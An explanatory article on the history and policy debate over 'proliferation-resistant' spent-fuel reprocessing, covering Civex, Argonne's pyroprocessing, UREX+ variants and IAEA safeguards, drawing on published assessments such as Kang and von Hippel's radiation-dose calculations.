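# Proliferation-resistant reprocessing: UREX+, the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership and South Korea's pyroprocessing programme

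## Reprocessing and the meaning of proliferation resistance

Reprocessing is the chemical treatment of spent nuclear fuel to recover plutonium, uranium or both. Plutonium can be used in reactor fuel or in bombs, so governments have argued for half a century over who may recover it and how. From the late 1970s, and especially after 2001, US officials and national laboratories described certain new methods as "proliferation-resistant" because the plutonium they yield stays mixed with other elements. The main candidates were UREX+, a family of water-based processes, and pyroprocessing, an electrochemical treatment in molten salt. The description helped justify the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which the George W. Bush administration launched in 2006, and featured throughout South Korea's long effort to win US consent for pyroprocessing. Critics inside and outside the US government doubted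 that the mixing made much difference. Much of their dispute with advocates was over what "resistant" meant and which actors the methods were meant to hinder.

### Spent fuel, plutonium and PUREX

Fresh fuel for a light-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, is uranium containing a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Inside the reactor, some uranium atoms split, releasing heat and leaving fragments called fission products, which are intensely radioactive at first. Other uranium atoms absorb neutrons without splitting and turn into heavier elements called transuranics, chiefly plutonium, neptunium, americium and curium. When the fuel comes out some years later, it is still mostly uranium, with around 5 per cent fission products and roughly 1 per cent plutonium.

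*Limited Proliferation-Resistance Benefits from Recycling Unseparated Transuranics and Lanthanides* (Kang and von Hippel, 2005) gives a calculated composition for the transuranics in spent fuel twenty years after it leaves the reactor: 82 per cent plutonium, about 11 per cent americium, between 6 and 7 per cent neptunium, and less than half of one per cent curium. A process that kept all the transuranics together would therefore still yield a product that was more than four-fifths plutonium.

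Governments' reasons for separating plutonium have changed over time. They first built reprocessing plants to supply weapons programmes, using fuel from reactors run for that purpose. European countries and Russia then began reprocessing fuel from power stations. Kang and von Hippel recount that planners there expected breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume, to spread commercially in the 1990s, and each breeder would need plutonium for its first core. Breeders did not spread on that scale, and the argument for reprocessing shifted to waste management. Transuranics stay radioactive for a very long time, and their heat limits how much waste a repository can hold. Kang and von Hippel cite an estimate that removing the transuranics first would let Yucca Mountain, the planned US repository in Nevada, hold the remaining waste from about five times as much spent fuel.

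As long as plutonium remains in spent fuel, anyone who wants it must move heavy, dangerously radioactive assemblies and then run a chemical plant to extract it. Reprocessing does that work in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, estimates the "conversion time" a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) gives one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and one to three weeks for plutonium in separated compounds. These planning figures are conservative because they assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The estimate of one to three weeks also covers plutonium in unirradiated mixtures and impure compounds, with pure compounds tending towards the short end of the range and mixtures towards the long end. By this measure, mixing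 the plutonium with other materials adds days or perhaps two weeks to the conversion time, which is less than the time saved by separating it from spent fuel.

The standard industrial method of reprocessing is PUREX, short for plutonium and uranium recovery by extraction, which US chemists developed in the 1940s for the weapons programme. Operators dissolve spent fuel in nitric acid and bring the liquid into contact with an organic solvent, which draws out the uranium and plutonium. Nearly all the fission products stay in the acid, along with the americium and curium, and become high-level waste. A further step separates the plutonium from the uranium. Some countries blend the plutonium back with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for ordinary reactors. Inspectors are mainly concerned with the separated plutonium, because it no longer contains the fission products that made the spent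 fuel hard to approach. It falls in the second row of the IAEA's table, which has the shorter conversion time. The developers of every process later labelled "proliferation-resistant" were trying to improve on PUREX.

### Two definitions, two adversaries

The most widely used definitions come from a working group of reactor and safeguards specialists at the Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on future reactor designs. The group's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) treats proliferation resistance as a characteristic of a whole nuclear energy system, meaning the reactors and the plants that make and treat their fuel. This characteristic "impedes the diversion or undeclared production of nuclear material", or the misuse of technology, by a host state that seeks nuclear weapons. The wording agrees with a definition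 from a 2002 IAEA workshop in Como, Italy. The working group had members from Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, so the two countries shared the definition well before they began arguing about pyroprocessing.

Physical protection is a separate characteristic that impedes sabotage and the theft of material suitable for nuclear explosives or for "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactivity without a nuclear explosion. The adversary is a terrorist group, a criminal gang or some other outsider, possibly with help from an employee. Definitions vary slightly. Hesketh, in an article on a method that the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory developed, counts only barriers built into the nuclear system, whereas the forum's definition can also include guards.

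Building a plant entirely underground is the forum's own example of a design feature that serves physical protection. A gang trying to steal plutonium would have to get through rock or a few well-guarded entrances. The government that owns the plant controls those entrances, so the rock would not delay it if it decided to send the plutonium to a weapons programme, and the depth might even help it hide the work from satellites. Underground construction therefore protects the plant against theft without making it more resistant to proliferation. Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2009) complained in *An Assessment of the Attractiveness of Material Associated with a MOX Fuel* that people in the field routinely confused physical protection with proliferation resistance.

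Radiation, the barrier cited most often in claims about mixed plutonium, has the same limitation. It is usually judged against the self-protection threshold, the dose rate above which material counts as too dangerous to steal by hand. Kang and von Hippel report that the IAEA's long-standing threshold is 1 sievert per hour at one metre, and that material above it qualifies for lighter physical protection. An hour at that distance can cause radiation sickness but would seldom kill, so it might not deter thieves who do not expect to survive. Following a technical review, Bathke and colleagues use 500 rad per hour, about five times the older figure. Both figures measure the danger to a person standing next to the material, but a state that runs a reprocessing plant works behind thick shielding with remote-controlled equipment, because it could not treat spent fuel otherwise.

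For the host state the forum's list of threats is a different one. The state may divert material from its declared stocks, or use a declared plant to make or process material it has not declared, and it may do either in secret or in the open. It may also copy the equipment of a declared plant at a hidden site. Against each of these routes the forum's method scores a system on six measures:

- the technical difficulty of the route
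- its cost
- the time it takes
- the type of fissile material at the end of it
- the probability that inspectors detect it
- the efficiency with which they can use staff and money to do so

Keeping plutonium mixed with other materials may improve the scores for difficulty, time or material type, but detection has to be assessed separately. The composition of the product is therefore not enough to show that a process meets the definition of proliferation resistance.

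Resistance also differs from risk. A National Academy of Sciences study for the US Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration described an approach in which analysts calculate proliferation risk from the probability that a state chooses a particular route to weapons, the probability that it succeeds, and the consequences if it does, summed over all routes. A more resistant fuel cycle lowers the odds of success and may deter a government from trying, but it does not affect why that government might want weapons, and people can look for ways around it. The forum's method deliberately leaves such matters out, since it assumes that the challenge occurs and evaluates only how the system would respond.

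The literature treats proliferation resistance as a matter of degree. Two large studies in 1980, one international and one by the US Department of Energy, concluded that no technical arrangement would be immune to misuse by a state determined to have weapons. The National Academy of Sciences reached a similar conclusion a generation later, finding that better barriers help but that a motivated state with enough technical skill can overcome them. Any new process should be judged by how much resistance it adds compared with PUREX and with leaving the spent fuel alone.

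### Intrinsic and extrinsic features

Analysts divide the features that provide proliferation resistance into two kinds. Intrinsic features belong to the material or the plant, such as the radioactivity of a product, the heat it gives off or the layout of the process equipment. Extrinsic features are measures that states and institutions take, such as treaties, export controls and international inspection. Under the IAEA's full definition, the degree of resistance depends on both kinds, including technical design, institutional arrangements and safeguards.

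Claims about new reprocessing methods relied heavily on intrinsic features, for an understandable reason. The National Academy of Sciences points out that evaluators were often assessing fuel cycles twenty or thirty years from deployment. They knew how fast a given isotope decays, but not which country would host the plant, how it would be laid out or what inspectors would be able to do there. The academy nevertheless considers extrinsic measures equally important and notes that they can change a great deal over a plant's life. Poorly monitored transport between two distant facilities, for instance, can undo much of the resistance designed into the process.

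The Generation IV International Forum describes intrinsic features as probably very difficult or impossible to alter, and therefore very robust. This is true of a half-life, but less obviously true of a mixture that comes out of a chemical plant when the state under suspicion owns the plant and employs the chemists. Much of the later dispute was about this point. The forum also accepts that an intrinsic feature may help indirectly, by making inspection cheaper or more reliable. Equally, a process that made inspection harder would weaken extrinsic measures, offsetting some of its intrinsic benefit.

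### Safeguards and what they can detect

The main extrinsic feature is safeguards, the measurements, inspections and other technical means the IAEA uses to check that states keep their promises about nuclear material. These promises come mostly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states renounces nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty also affirms a right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and does not ban reprocessing, so a state can lawfully separate plutonium if it declares the material and allows inspections.

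In such a state the IAEA looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It speaks of "credible assurances" rather than certainty, and expects the risk of early detection to deter a government from attempting any of these.

In planning safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should cause alarm. This is the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which includes an allowance for processing losses and so exceeds the physical minimum. The same figure applies to plutonium from power stations and to plutonium that a government made for weapons. A tonne of spent fuel that is 1 per cent plutonium contains about 10 kg of it, slightly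 more than a significant quantity.

Material accountancy is the part of safeguards that checks the records for such an amount. The operator starts with the stock at the beginning of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with a measurement of the stock at the end. Inspectors examine the records and make their own measurements. This is fairly simple at a reactor, because fuel comes in assemblies that can be counted. In a reprocessing plant, the plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as a solution and later as a powder. Some sticks to the equipment and no measurement is exact, so the calculated and measured amounts rarely match to the gram. The difference is called "material unaccounted for".

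At an industrial reprocessing plant, a small percentage error in measurement can amount to a large quantity of plutonium. If a plant treats 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing some 8,000 kg of plutonium, an illustrative measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is why the IAEA includes the removal of material under cover of the accounting difference among the concealment methods it lists, and why it watches for protracted diversion, in which a state takes a little at a time. Inspectors respond with cameras, seals and more frequent checks. Conversion times help to set the schedule, so plutonium that is weeks away from use in a weapon needs closer monitoring than plutonium still in spent fuel.

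All this assumes that the state wants to hide its activities. In breakout, a state openly withdraws from its non-proliferation commitments or violates them, as North Korea did when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Generation IV International Forum treated breakout separately from diversion, misuse and theft when it tested its method on an example fast reactor. Detection matters little once a government has announced what it is doing. The work left before it has a weapon is more important, and that depends on the plants it already owns and the form of its stored plutonium.

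### US policy before 2001

The United States turned against reprocessing after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. India had made it with plutonium separated using declassified US technology, and, as Kang and von Hippel note, the United States had also supplied training and equipment. The case therefore involved proliferation by the host state rather than theft. The Ford and Carter administrations responded by opposing further exports of reprocessing technology to countries they saw as proliferation risks. They also decided that civil nuclear power had no near-term need for recycled plutonium, so the United States could store the spent fuel from its own reactors. The Clinton administration restated this position in a September 1993 policy statement, declaring that the United States "does not encourage the civil use of plutonium" and accordingly did no plutonium reprocessing itself.

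## Pyroprocessing and the first claims of resistance, 1978–2001

In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing and the commercial breeder reactor in the United States. The nuclear industry responded on 27 February 1978, when scientists from Britain and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research arm of the US electric utilities, announced Civex, a reprocessing method meant to keep plutonium too impure for a bomb at every stage.

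### Civex

A Civex plant would start much like a PUREX plant, but operators would draw off only the surplus uranium, leaving the plutonium mixed with about four times as much uranium and some of the fission products. The mixture would be so radioactive that the plant would need at least four feet of concrete shielding. Workers in the same complex would make it into new breeder fuel by remote control. *Civex*, an article in the institute's journal, presented this as a "diversion-proof" fuel cycle and reported that its proponents hoped to reopen the breeder option. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called its 1978 paper *CIVEX Fuel Cycle: The Solution to Nuclear Proliferation*.

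EPRI's own experts were more careful that December, when they briefed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear plants. Starr, Cohen and colleagues (1978) said in *Technology of Nuclear Fuel Cycles Pertinent to Material Diversion* that purifying plutonium from a Civex plant should be about as complicated, and take about as long, as extracting it from stored spent fuel. They wanted to reduce the risk of recycling only to that of leaving the fuel in storage, because a government that found the civil plant too awkward could build a small, crude reprocessing plant of its own. They cited an Oak Ridge estimate that this would take four to six months, so any longer delay inside the civil plant would gain little. Civex's proponents thought a state would need a similar time, four to five months, to rebuild one of their plants and obtain weapons material from it.

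Starr and colleagues also told the commission that technical barriers could reduce the risk from terrorists and from "sudden national decisions". But they considered premeditated diversion by a state the principal risk, and wrote that "technology cannot prevent" it. The Heritage Foundation paper similarly said that Civex was meant to stop a government from suddenly seizing commercial plutonium, but that a government with enough time and money could still build weapons by other means.

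The Carter administration was interested in Civex. Lyman (2006), in *The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership*, recounts that Joseph Nye, then at the State Department, called it "an example of the kind of ...". The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a multinational study that Carter had initiated, reviewed it. Industry was more enthusiastic. According to *Civex nuclear fuel cycle examined by U. S. team*, a panel of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, expected Civex plants to cost more to build than PUREX plants and about the same to run. The panel recommended further development and thought the advantages worth twenty years of research.

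Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were less enthusiastic. GAO's *Nuclear Reactor Options to Reduce the Risk of Proliferation* (1979) compared Civex with several simpler proposals. One was co-processing, which keeps plutonium and uranium together throughout the plant. GAO thought the extra chemistry needed to separate them might defeat terrorists, but a state could obtain pure plutonium from the same plant with "marginal adjustments to operating conditions". Co-processing alone was therefore not a major step against proliferation by nations. Another proposal was spiking, which means deliberately contaminating plutonium with strongly radioactive material. This would deter thieves, but a state could remove the contaminant in a heavily shielded facility.

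GAO accepted that Civex, which combined co-processing with spiking, would make the plutonium fuel cycle more proliferation-resistant. It reported proponents' claim that terrorists would find it virtually impossible to steal the plutonium, but added that a state could still alter or rebuild parts of the plant. Lyman, a critic of reprocessing at the Union of Concerned Scientists, later wrote that GAO had found Civex and similar approaches would have little impact on diversion by states. His summary is harsher than GAO's own assessment, which was most dismissive of co-processing alone. Still, GAO expected Civex to give more protection against thieves than against governments.

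### The other reviews of mixed plutonium

A few weeks after the Civex announcement, chemists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined much the same options, focusing on the case where a state owns the plant. In *Fuel Cycles Using Adulterated Plutonium*, Brooksbank, Bigelow and colleagues (1978) began with the easiest change, blending purified plutonium with uranium immediately after separating them. They thought this would have little effect on proliferation, because a government could stop blending whenever it wanted the plutonium.

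Co-processing looked somewhat better because uranium and plutonium never separate in normal operation. But operators would have to remove some of the uranium to get the right proportions for reactor fuel, and Brooksbank and colleagues reported general agreement that a plant able to do this could be readjusted to make pure plutonium. Co-processing would therefore resist diversion only under "full control over the physical facilities", which a host state has over its own plant.

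They rated Civex higher against both states and thieves, provided the plant could not make highly purified plutonium. No one had yet demonstrated this. The radioactivity would also stay with the plutonium through every later step, so engineers would have to redesign fuel fabrication and the rest of the cycle.

Other reviews from the period were no more enthusiastic about mixing as a barrier. In the Savannah River Laboratory paper *Reprocessing and Fuel Fabrication Systems*, Field and Tooper found that co-processing and spiking offered only "limited resistance to diversion". Allied-General Nuclear Services presented *Variations of uranium and plutonium coprocessing as proliferation-resistant alternatives* in November 1979. The company had reason to want a favourable answer, because it had a large reprocessing plant nearly ready to operate at Barnwell, South Carolina, and Carter's policy prevented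 it from getting a licence. It nevertheless concluded that none of the variants offered a purely technical way to eliminate the potential for proliferation. For a version that left some fission products in the plutonium, it wanted a demonstration that the safeguards built into the piping would reliably keep the process from reverting to purification.

In *Coprocessing*, Pobereskin, Kok and Madia (1978) studied a more ambitious mixture, in which the plant would recover uranium, plutonium and the other heavy elements as one group. They found that this would take only a simple modification of PUREX. Engineers could keep familiar equipment, but the modification was less reassuring as a barrier against the plant's owner, who might find it simple to undo.

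Almost all of this work was on paper, and Civex never reached a commercial plant. President Reagan lifted the ban on commercial reprocessing in 1981 but expected private companies to pay for it, and according to Lyman the economics were too poor. The idea of a deliberately impure product survived in a different technology, high-temperature metal processing, which Starr and colleagues had listed among the possible forms of Civex. The Heritage Foundation had cited an existing example, Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho, where operators had for some years removed spent fuel, reprocessed it and returned it to the reactor entirely by remote control.

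### How pyroprocessing works

EBR-II belonged to Argonne National Laboratory, which in 1984 began developing a successor design, the Integral Fast Reactor. A fast reactor does not slow its neutrons down, and fast neutrons can split all the transuranics, including those that build up as waste in ordinary reactors. Argonne's reactor would use metal fuel and liquid sodium coolant. It was "integral" because a small plant on the same site would reprocess its used fuel into new fuel. For this plant, Argonne developed the electrochemical method now known as pyroprocessing.

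In outline, the plant works like this:

1. Operators chop up the spent metal fuel inside a shielded room with an atmosphere of argon gas, and load the pieces into metal baskets.
2. They lower the baskets into an electrorefiner, a vessel of molten chloride salt at about 500 °C, and pass an electric current through it. Uranium leaves the baskets and collects as metal on a steel electrode.
3. The transuranics dissolve in the salt and build up there. To recover them, operators use a different kind of electrode, which collects plutonium together with the other transuranics, a good deal of uranium and some of the lanthanides, the group of fission products that behave most like transuranics in the salt.
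4. Operators heat the metal from the electrodes in a furnace under vacuum to drive off the salt clinging to it, and melt it into ingots.
5. They cast the transuranic mixture into new fuel, again by remote control.

Two kinds of waste remain. Operators cast the metal tubes that held the fuel into an ingot, along with the fission products that did not dissolve. Other fission products build up in the salt, which operators eventually bind in a ceramic.

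Fuel from an ordinary light-water reactor is an oxide, but the electrorefiner needs metal, so the plant first has to remove the oxygen. The fuel can then follow much the same route as metal fuel. This extra stage adds equipment and another place where inspectors have to keep track of plutonium, which is already hard to measure in this kind of plant.

### Argonne's case for the Integral Fast Reactor

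Argonne based its argument for proliferation resistance on the combination of reactor, plant and product. With the reactor and plant on one site, recovered plutonium would not have to travel on public roads or railways, where it is most exposed to theft. GAO had credited co-location with this advantage in 1979, but it was considering large centres under international management or inside countries that already had nuclear weapons. Under Argonne's plan, each group of reactors would have its own small reprocessing plant, so a country that bought the reactors would also get the plant and staff who knew how to run it. This arrangement protects against theft much better than it protects against misuse by the host state.

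The second part of the case was that the product was impure. Figures that Kang and von Hippel take from an Argonne paper imply that only about a fifth of it by weight would be transuranics. Anyone seeking the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium would have to remove at least 40 kg of the mixture and then process it further. William Hannum, a physicist who worked on the Integral Fast Reactor, stresses this point in an essay comparing safeguards for different fuel cycles. He argues that diverted material would be useless for weapons without a PUREX-type plant, which a country relying on pyroprocessing would not otherwise need, so a government caught building one would have no innocent explanation. This is a serious argument about states, but it depends on someone finding the extra plant. EPRI's experts had quoted an estimate in 1978 of four to six months for a small, crude plant,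 so inspectors might not have long to look.

The third part was radiation. Argonne's paper assumed that fuel would be back in the reactor 100 days after leaving it, when some of the lanthanides that stay with the transuranics are still intensely radioactive. Argonne calculated a dose rate of 4 sieverts per hour at one metre from 10 kg of product, of which about 2 kg would be transuranics. For a complete fuel assembly, with about 90 kg of product, it calculated 10 sieverts per hour.

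Both results are well above the IAEA's traditional self-protection threshold of 1 sievert per hour. Without medical care, about half of the people who spent an hour one metre from the 10 kg batch would probably die. Bathke and colleagues later used a stricter threshold of roughly 5 sieverts per hour, which the assembly would exceed and the 10 kg batch would narrowly miss. The radiation from fuel recycled this quickly would have been a real obstacle to theft, but much less of one to a host state with a shielded plant.

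Argonne's figures do not apply to the spent fuel that the United States had in storage. That fuel had left its reactors more than ten years earlier on average, and cerium-144, the lanthanide that supplied most of the lasting radiation in the product, loses half its activity about every nine months. A plant treating old light-water fuel would therefore lack the 100-day turnaround and the strong radiation that came with it. Unless someone built fast reactors next to it, the plant would also lack the single site, since fuel would arrive from power stations around the country and the recovered plutonium would have to go elsewhere for use. The fuel was also oxide, so the plant would need the extra conversion stage.

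Only the impurity of the product would carry over to a plant for light-water fuel. Hannum accepts that such a plant might need safeguards similar in approach to those for PUREX, although it would still produce no separated plutonium. He expects inspection to be more straightforward at a fast reactor's own plant than at a PUREX plant, because the operators work in separate batches with simple equipment.

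### Cancellation, Idaho's own fuel and the 2001 energy policy

Congress ended the Integral Fast Reactor programme in 1994, about three years before Argonne expected to finish it. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, and Senator John Kerry led the opposition. They argued that the reactor would undermine US efforts against proliferation, although its developers had presented proliferation resistance as one of its advantages. Hannum blames the decision on "exaggerated concern" about proliferation. Neither he nor von Hippel, who was then advising the Clinton White House on science, is a detached witness, because both had a part in this history.

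Pyroprocessing continued after the programme ended because the Department of Energy could not simply bury EBR-II's fuel rods, which contained metallic sodium that reacts violently with water. *Developments of Spent Nuclear Fuel Pyroprocessing Technology at Idaho National Laboratory* (Simpson, 2012) describes how Argonne's Idaho branch, later part of Idaho National Laboratory, ran a demonstration on this fuel from 1996 to 1999. The department judged the demonstration a success and chose pyroprocessing for the rest of the fuel. The laboratory also received a small amount of fuel from the Fast Flux Test Facility, a research reactor in Washington State.

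Simpson's totals are in tonnes of heavy metal and cover June 1996 to about the beginning of 2012. Driver fuel is the enriched fuel that keeps a fast reactor's chain reaction going. Blanket fuel is the uranium around it, which absorbs stray neutrons and partly turns into plutonium.

| Fuel | Initial stock | Treated | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-II driver | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Fast Flux Test Facility driver | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
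| EBR-II blanket | 22.4 | 3.6 | 18.8 |
| Total | 25.75 | 4.62 | 21.13 |

In more than fifteen years Idaho had treated 4.62 tonnes, or 18 per cent of the fuel, at an average of about 0.3 tonnes a year. An industrial plant with a capacity of 800 tonnes a year would handle that amount in a little over two days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the technology, since Simpson mentions a lack of funding for continuous operation and the equipment began as a research project. But Idaho's experience could not show how a commercial-scale pyroprocessing plant would perform, or how inspectors would cope with one.

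The Idaho work also tested only part of Argonne's argument. It showed that operators could run the electrorefiner remotely on real spent fuel and recover uranium. But the laboratory was preparing waste for disposal and did not make new fuel, so there was no closed loop between plant and reactor. The work also could not show the effect of recycling fuel after 100 days, because EBR-II had shut down in 1994 and its fuel was already too old when treatment began in June 1996.

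Pyroprocessing returned to national policy in 2001, a few months after George W. Bush took office. In its National Energy Policy report, Vice President Cheney's energy task force recommended that the United States re-examine its policies to allow research, development and deployment of "fuel conditioning methods (such as pyroprocessing)". The task force said such methods "reduce waste streams and enhance proliferation resistance", in a passage quoted by Kang and von Hippel. The recommendation came seven years after Congress cancelled the reactor for which Argonne had made that claim. The United States had no fast reactor programme ready to supply freshly discharged metal fuel, and the waste it most wanted to reduce was old oxide fuel from light-water reactors.

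## UREX+ and the radiation it was said to retain, 2002–2006

In December 2002 President Bush issued a directive on weapons of mass destruction. It committed the United States to keep discouraging the accumulation of separated plutonium, but also to develop fuel treatment methods that were "more proliferation resistant". The Department of Energy launched the Advanced Fuel Cycle Initiative (AFCI) the following year to do the research. In testimony to Congress quoted by Kang and von Hippel, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham put waste first, saying the research could make the best use of the Yucca Mountain repository and might reduce the need for others. He added that it would help national security by reducing stocks of commercial plutonium.

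### Heat and space at Yucca Mountain

The law limited Yucca Mountain to 63,000 tonnes of civilian spent fuel. The department told Congress in 2003 that US reactors would reach that total in 2015, while Dixon and Piet expected them to pass it by 2010 (*Impact of Nuclear Energy Futures on Advanced Fuel Cycle Options*). The energy secretary also had to tell Congress before 2010 whether the country needed a second repository. Piet, Dixon and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Objectives, Strategies, and Challenges for the Advanced Fuel Cycle Initiative* that the initiative's aim for waste was to delay that need by a century or more.

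Congress could change the legal limit on waste in the mountain, but the physical limit depended on heat. Stillman, Bauer and colleagues (2004), in *Follow-up Analyses for the ANTT Review*, modelled the heating for the subcommittee that advised the department on the initiative. The planned tunnels were 81 metres apart, and the rock midway between them had to stay below 96 °C so that water could drain through it. In the model, ventilation carried off most of the heat for the first 75 years. The rock between the tunnels then warmed slowly and reached its peak temperature about 1,600 years after disposal.

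Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which produce much of the early heat, have half-lives of about thirty years and would have decayed long before then. The heat that limited the repository came mostly from transuranics, especially americium-241, which keeps forming as plutonium-241 decays. Stillman and colleagues calculated that removing plutonium and americium would let each metre of tunnel hold the waste from four to six times as much fuel. Removing the caesium and strontium as well would raise this to forty to fifty times.

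PUREX leaves americium in the waste, so AFCI needed a process that separated spent fuel more finely. Waste management was a reason to extract both plutonium and americium, but not to keep them together, because the repository would benefit just as much if the americium were extracted separately.

The waste benefit also depended on fast reactors, which the United States did not have. *Fuel Cycle Scenario Definition, Evaluation, and Trade-Offs* (Piet, Matthern and colleagues, 2006), a study for three national laboratories, compared several recycling strategies. AFCI's goal was to increase repository capacity by a factor of ten to fifty. Recycling in ordinary light-water reactors alone would increase it only two or three times, because heavier transuranics build up in the fuel until operators have to discard it. The strategy closest to the department's later plans could meet the goal, but about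 27 per cent of the reactor fleet would have to be fast reactors.

### The claim for UREX and the changing product

UREX, short for uranium extraction, removes the uranium from dissolved spent fuel and leaves the plutonium with everything else. The department told Congress in 2003 that the process could reduce proliferation risk by keeping plutonium mixed with other radioactive elements, "rendering the plutonium unusable for weapons applications". That was a much stronger claim than the Civex proponents' hope of making civil plutonium no easier to use than stored spent fuel.

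UREX by itself did not make reactor fuel, so the laboratories added steps and called the result UREX+. Regalbuto's *Alternative separation and extraction* describes these processes as modules that designers link to get the outputs they want. Designers could therefore choose what stayed with the plutonium, and that choice changed several times.

Argonne ran the first complete UREX+ demonstration in 2003, on a Big Rock Point reactor fuel pin that had cooled for 21 years. *Lab-Scale Demonstration of the UREX+ Process* (Vandegrift, Regalbuto and colleagues, 2004) reports that the process produced separate streams of uranium, technetium, caesium with strontium, plutonium with neptunium, and americium with curium. The plutonium stream contained 99.5 per cent of the fuel's plutonium and 71 per cent of its neptunium. This stream was intended to be pure enough for ordinary mixed-oxide fuel, so nearly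 all the strongly radioactive elements had to be removed from it.

This was hard to reconcile with what the department had told Congress. Kang and von Hippel modelled twenty-year-old fuel, in which a mixture of all the plutonium and neptunium would be about 93 per cent plutonium. They point out that neptunium-237 is less radioactive than the plutonium, so adding it does nothing to deter a thief.

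Lyman counts three UREX+ products that the department had at various times described as something other than "separated plutonium". The table also lists the option of diluting a product with uranium.

| Version | What stays with the plutonium | Effect on radiation |
|---|---|---|
| UREX+ as Argonne first demonstrated it | Neptunium | No useful increase |
| UREX+1a | Neptunium, americium and curium | Some increase, mainly from curium and americium |
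| UREX+1 | Neptunium, americium, curium and the lanthanides | Large increase at first, fading as the lanthanides decay |
| Versions diluted with uranium | Any of these mixtures, with uranium added | Almost none from the uranium itself |

Uranium adds weight and bulk but very little radiation. In Stillman and colleagues' data, a gram of uranium-238 emits about a hundred-thousandth as much gamma energy as a gram of plutonium-239. Lyman argues that blending with uranium alone would not change how intensively the IAEA inspects the material or how heavily it should be guarded under international standards. He makes this point about Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, whose product was to be half plutonium and half uranium.

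By 2006 the department preferred UREX+1a, which kept all the transuranics together. Critics replied that the product would still be only weakly radioactive, and according to Lyman, Argonne then suggested UREX+1, which would keep the lanthanides too. Argonne officials circulated a plan in which the lanthanides would protect the material on its way from large central plants to fast reactors around the country. A small chemical plant at each reactor site would then remove them before the plutonium went into fuel. A radiation barrier makes sense during transport, but this one would be removed at every reactor site, and Lyman estimated that there could be about fifty such sites by 2050.

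### The supporters' case

The most favourable assessment came from a committee that AFCI's managers convened to review possible fuels for recycling in light-water reactors. Its nine members came from France, Britain, Japan and the United States, and several worked for organisations with a stake in reprocessing, including British Nuclear Fuels. Their report, *An Evaluation of the Proliferation Resistant Characteristics of Light Water Reactor Fuel* (Baron, Brown and colleagues, 2004), concluded that research on UREX had "the potential for a major nonproliferation advance".

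The committee meant UREX together with other improvements, some of which did not yet exist. It thought that, if the research succeeded, a complete system of UREX, advanced safeguards and new fuels could roughly meet the "Spent Fuel Standard", meaning that the plutonium would be about as hard to obtain and use as plutonium in spent fuel. It recommended that researchers try adding americium "to increase the radiation barrier", which suggests that the plutonium–neptunium product did not already have a good one. It left to separate studies any detailed evaluation of how the plutonium's isotopic make-up would affect its use in weapons. It accepted that there was no technical fix, but thought technical and institutional measures could help considerably.

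Baron and colleagues gave two arguments for neptunium that did not depend on its radiation as a deterrent. One of its decay products gives off a recognisable signal, which inspectors might use to track the plutonium through a plant in real time. Neptunium in fuel also turns partly into plutonium-238 during irradiation, and the committee expected this to make the plutonium less useful for weapons after its next trip through a reactor. Kang and von Hippel also note this second argument. That benefit would come too late to help protect the product leaving the UREX+ plant.

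Lyman doubted that mixed products would make inspection easier. Americium and curium give off radiation that interferes with some methods of measuring plutonium, and the department's rules would require plant operators to account for neptunium and americium too. Baron and colleagues were writing about a neptunium tracer in a stream without curium, so both sides could be right about their respective products. But the department moved from that product to UREX+1a, where Lyman's objection is stronger.

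Supporters also claimed that recycling would reduce proliferation risks beyond the reprocessing plant. Baron and colleagues expected it to burn plutonium until only a small working stock remained. Without recycling, they said, the total would keep growing for as long as nuclear power lasted and would remain "a magnet for potential proliferators". Lineberry, Benedict and Solbrig (2004), in *Avoiding Need for Multiple Repositories in a Nuclear Growth Scenario*, similarly warned of the proliferation risks of having many repositories around the world. These arguments concern the distant future and depend on the fast reactors that were missing in 2004. They must also be weighed against the plutonium that plants would separate and move in the meantime.

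### Kang and von Hippel's calculation

In 2005 Kang, a researcher in Seoul, and von Hippel, at Princeton, tested the claim about radiation. They asked what hourly dose a person would receive one metre from a kilogram of plutonium, and how much that would change if the other transuranics stayed mixed with it. They could then compare the answers with the IAEA's self-protection threshold of 1 sievert per hour at the same distance.

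They began with modern light-water reactor fuel containing 4.4 per cent uranium-235, which had spent almost four years in a reactor and released 53 megawatt-days of heat per kilogram. They used ORIGEN 2.1, a standard computer code, to calculate the mixture of isotopes twenty years after discharge. For hypothetical one-kilogram metal balls of different compositions, they used a Los Alamos code to calculate how much of its own radiation each ball would absorb, then converted the rest into doses with published factors. They checked some of the larger contributions by hand.

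By their hand calculation, a kilogram of americium-241 would give a dose rate of 0.54 sieverts per hour at one metre if all its main gamma radiation escaped. But that radiation is so weak that the ball absorbs all but about one part in four hundred, which reduces the dose rate to roughly 0.0014 sieverts per hour.

Here are the totals for the two materials at the centre of the dispute, in millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) per hour:

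| One-kilogram ball | Gamma dose | Neutron dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium from the spent fuel | 0.0052 | 0.0033 | 0.0085 |
| All transuranics from the spent fuel | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

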